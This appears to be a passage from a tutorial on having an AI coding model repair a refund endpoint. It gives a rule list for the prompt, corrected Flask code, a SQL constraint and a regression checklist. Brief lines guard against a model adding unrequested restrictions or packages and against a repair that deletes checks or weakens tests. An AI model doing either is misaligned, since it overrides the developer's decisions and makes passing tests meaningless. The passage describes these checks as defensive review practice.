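1. Only the order's buyer may request a refund. Other logged-in
   users, including support staff, get 403.
2. "amount" is a whole number of dollars, from 1 to the price paid.
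   Reject anything else with 400. Ignore other fields.
3. Each order gets at most one refund, even if two requests arrive
   at once.
4. A customer may send five refund requests an hour, counted across
   all servers. Further requests get 429.

Failures
5. Move no money unless the fraud service returns True.
6. Save a pending refund and its idempotency key before paying.
   Use the same key for every retry.
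7. If the provider refuses, delete the pending refund. If its reply
   is missing or unclear, keep the refund pending and return an error.
8. A scheduled job finishes pending refunds.
9. Let unexpected exceptions propagate. Never replace one with a
   default that allows a payment.

Read the other functions that load orders or pay money before you
start. Do not add packages or further restrictions. If you think one
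is needed, explain why and wait for an answer.

Write tests for every rule and failure, and for valid refunds of 1
and of the full price.
```

Several lines address problems from the experiments. "Ignore other fields" prevents the login service's mistake, and the limit on packages avoids the growth that Andročec measured. The instruction to ask about further restrictions lets the model point out a gap in the list without guessing at the shop's policy.

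### The corrected program

This version enforces all nine rules. `over_limit` keeps its count of the customer's requests in storage that all the shop's servers share. The provider's reply has the status "paid" once the money has gone. The provider keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours.

```python
@app.post("/orders/<int:order_id>/refund")
@login_required
def refund(order_id):
    if over_limit(current_user, per_hour=5):
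        abort(429)

    order = db.get_order_or_404(order_id, lock=True)
    if order.buyer_id != current_user.id:
        abort(403)

    amount = request.json.get("amount")
    if type(amount) is not int or not 1 <= amount <= order.amount_paid:
        abort(400)

    row = db.get_refund(order.id)
    if row and row.status == "paid":
        return {"error": "already refunded"}, 409
    if row is None:
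        if not fraud_check_allows(order, amount):
            return {"error": "refused"}, 403
        row = db.add_refund(order.id, amount, key=new_random_key(),
                            status="pending")
        db.commit()                      # saved before any money moves

    try:
        settle(row)
    except PaymentRefused:
        return {"error": "payment refused"}, 502
    return {"refunded": row.amount}, 200

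def fraud_check_allows(order, amount):
    try:
        answer = fraud_service.allows(order.id, amount, timeout=2)
    except (TimeoutError, ConnectionError):
        log.exception("No fraud check for order %s", order.id)
        abort(503)
    return answer is True

def settle(row):
    if row.age_in_hours > 20:            # the key will soon expire
        raise PaymentUnconfirmed         # a person must check this one
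    try:
        reply = provider.pay(row.order.buyer_account, row.amount,
                             idempotency_key=row.key)
    except PaymentRefused:
        db.delete_refund(row)            # the buyer can start again
        db.commit()
        raise
    if getattr(reply, "status", None) != "paid":
        raise PaymentUnconfirmed         # the row stays pending
    db.mark_paid(row)
    db.commit()

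def finish_pending_refunds():            # runs every ten minutes
    for row in db.pending_refunds():
        try:
            if provider.payment_status(row.key) == "paid":
                db.mark_paid(row)
                db.commit()
            else:
                settle(row)
        except Exception:                # log it, then try the next row
            db.rollback()
            log.exception("Could not finish a pending refund")
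```

The broad handler in the scheduled job is deliberate, and it never marks a refund as paid. An employee should receive an alert about any row still pending after 20 hours, because its key is about to expire.

The database also needs the rule that allows only one refund row per order:

```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds ADD UNIQUE (order_id);
```

If the shop also lets support staff approve held refunds, `pay_held_refund` must also use the same row and call `settle`. Otherwise, the approval page and the repaired function could each pay a refund for the same order. The developer should search the whole project for other calls to `provider.pay`.

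### What to rerun after a repair

A repair can break a check that worked before. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of repeated repairs to infrastructure code, measures security after every round for this reason. For the refund program, each round should include these steps:

1. Run the test that exposed the gap on both versions. It should fail on the old code and pass on the new code.
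2. Request valid refunds of 1 and 100 on separate orders of 100.
3. Rerun the tests for bad amounts, for every type of caller and for six requests in an hour.
4. Make each outside call fail again, then restore it and run the scheduled job. No refund should remain pending without an alert, and the provider should never have sent more than 100.
5. Delete each new guard in turn and confirm that a test fails.
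6. Read the whole change for deleted checks and weakened tests. If it adds packages, scan them for known vulnerabilities.

Some of the old tests need updating first. The corrected program no longer calls `db.add_ledger_row`, so a test that makes that function fail would pass without testing anything. The replacement should target the two database calls that the program now makes:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("call", ["add_refund", "mark_paid"])
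def test_database_write_fails(call, buyer, order_of_100, payments,
                              monkeypatch):
    url = f"/orders/{order_of_100.id}/refund"
    with monkeypatch.context() as m:
        m.setattr(db, call, broken)
        buyer.post(url, json={"amount": 100})
    buyer.post(url, json={"amount": 100})      # the database works again
    assert sum(payments) == 100
    assert db.get_refund(order_of_100.id).status == "paid"
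```

The stand-in for the provider now has to return the status "paid" and store idempotency keys, or this test will fail even though the program is correct.

The new rate limit can also interfere with the old tests. If one customer sends all seven bad amounts, the last two requests get a 429 instead of the expected 400. Resetting the counter before each case prevents this.
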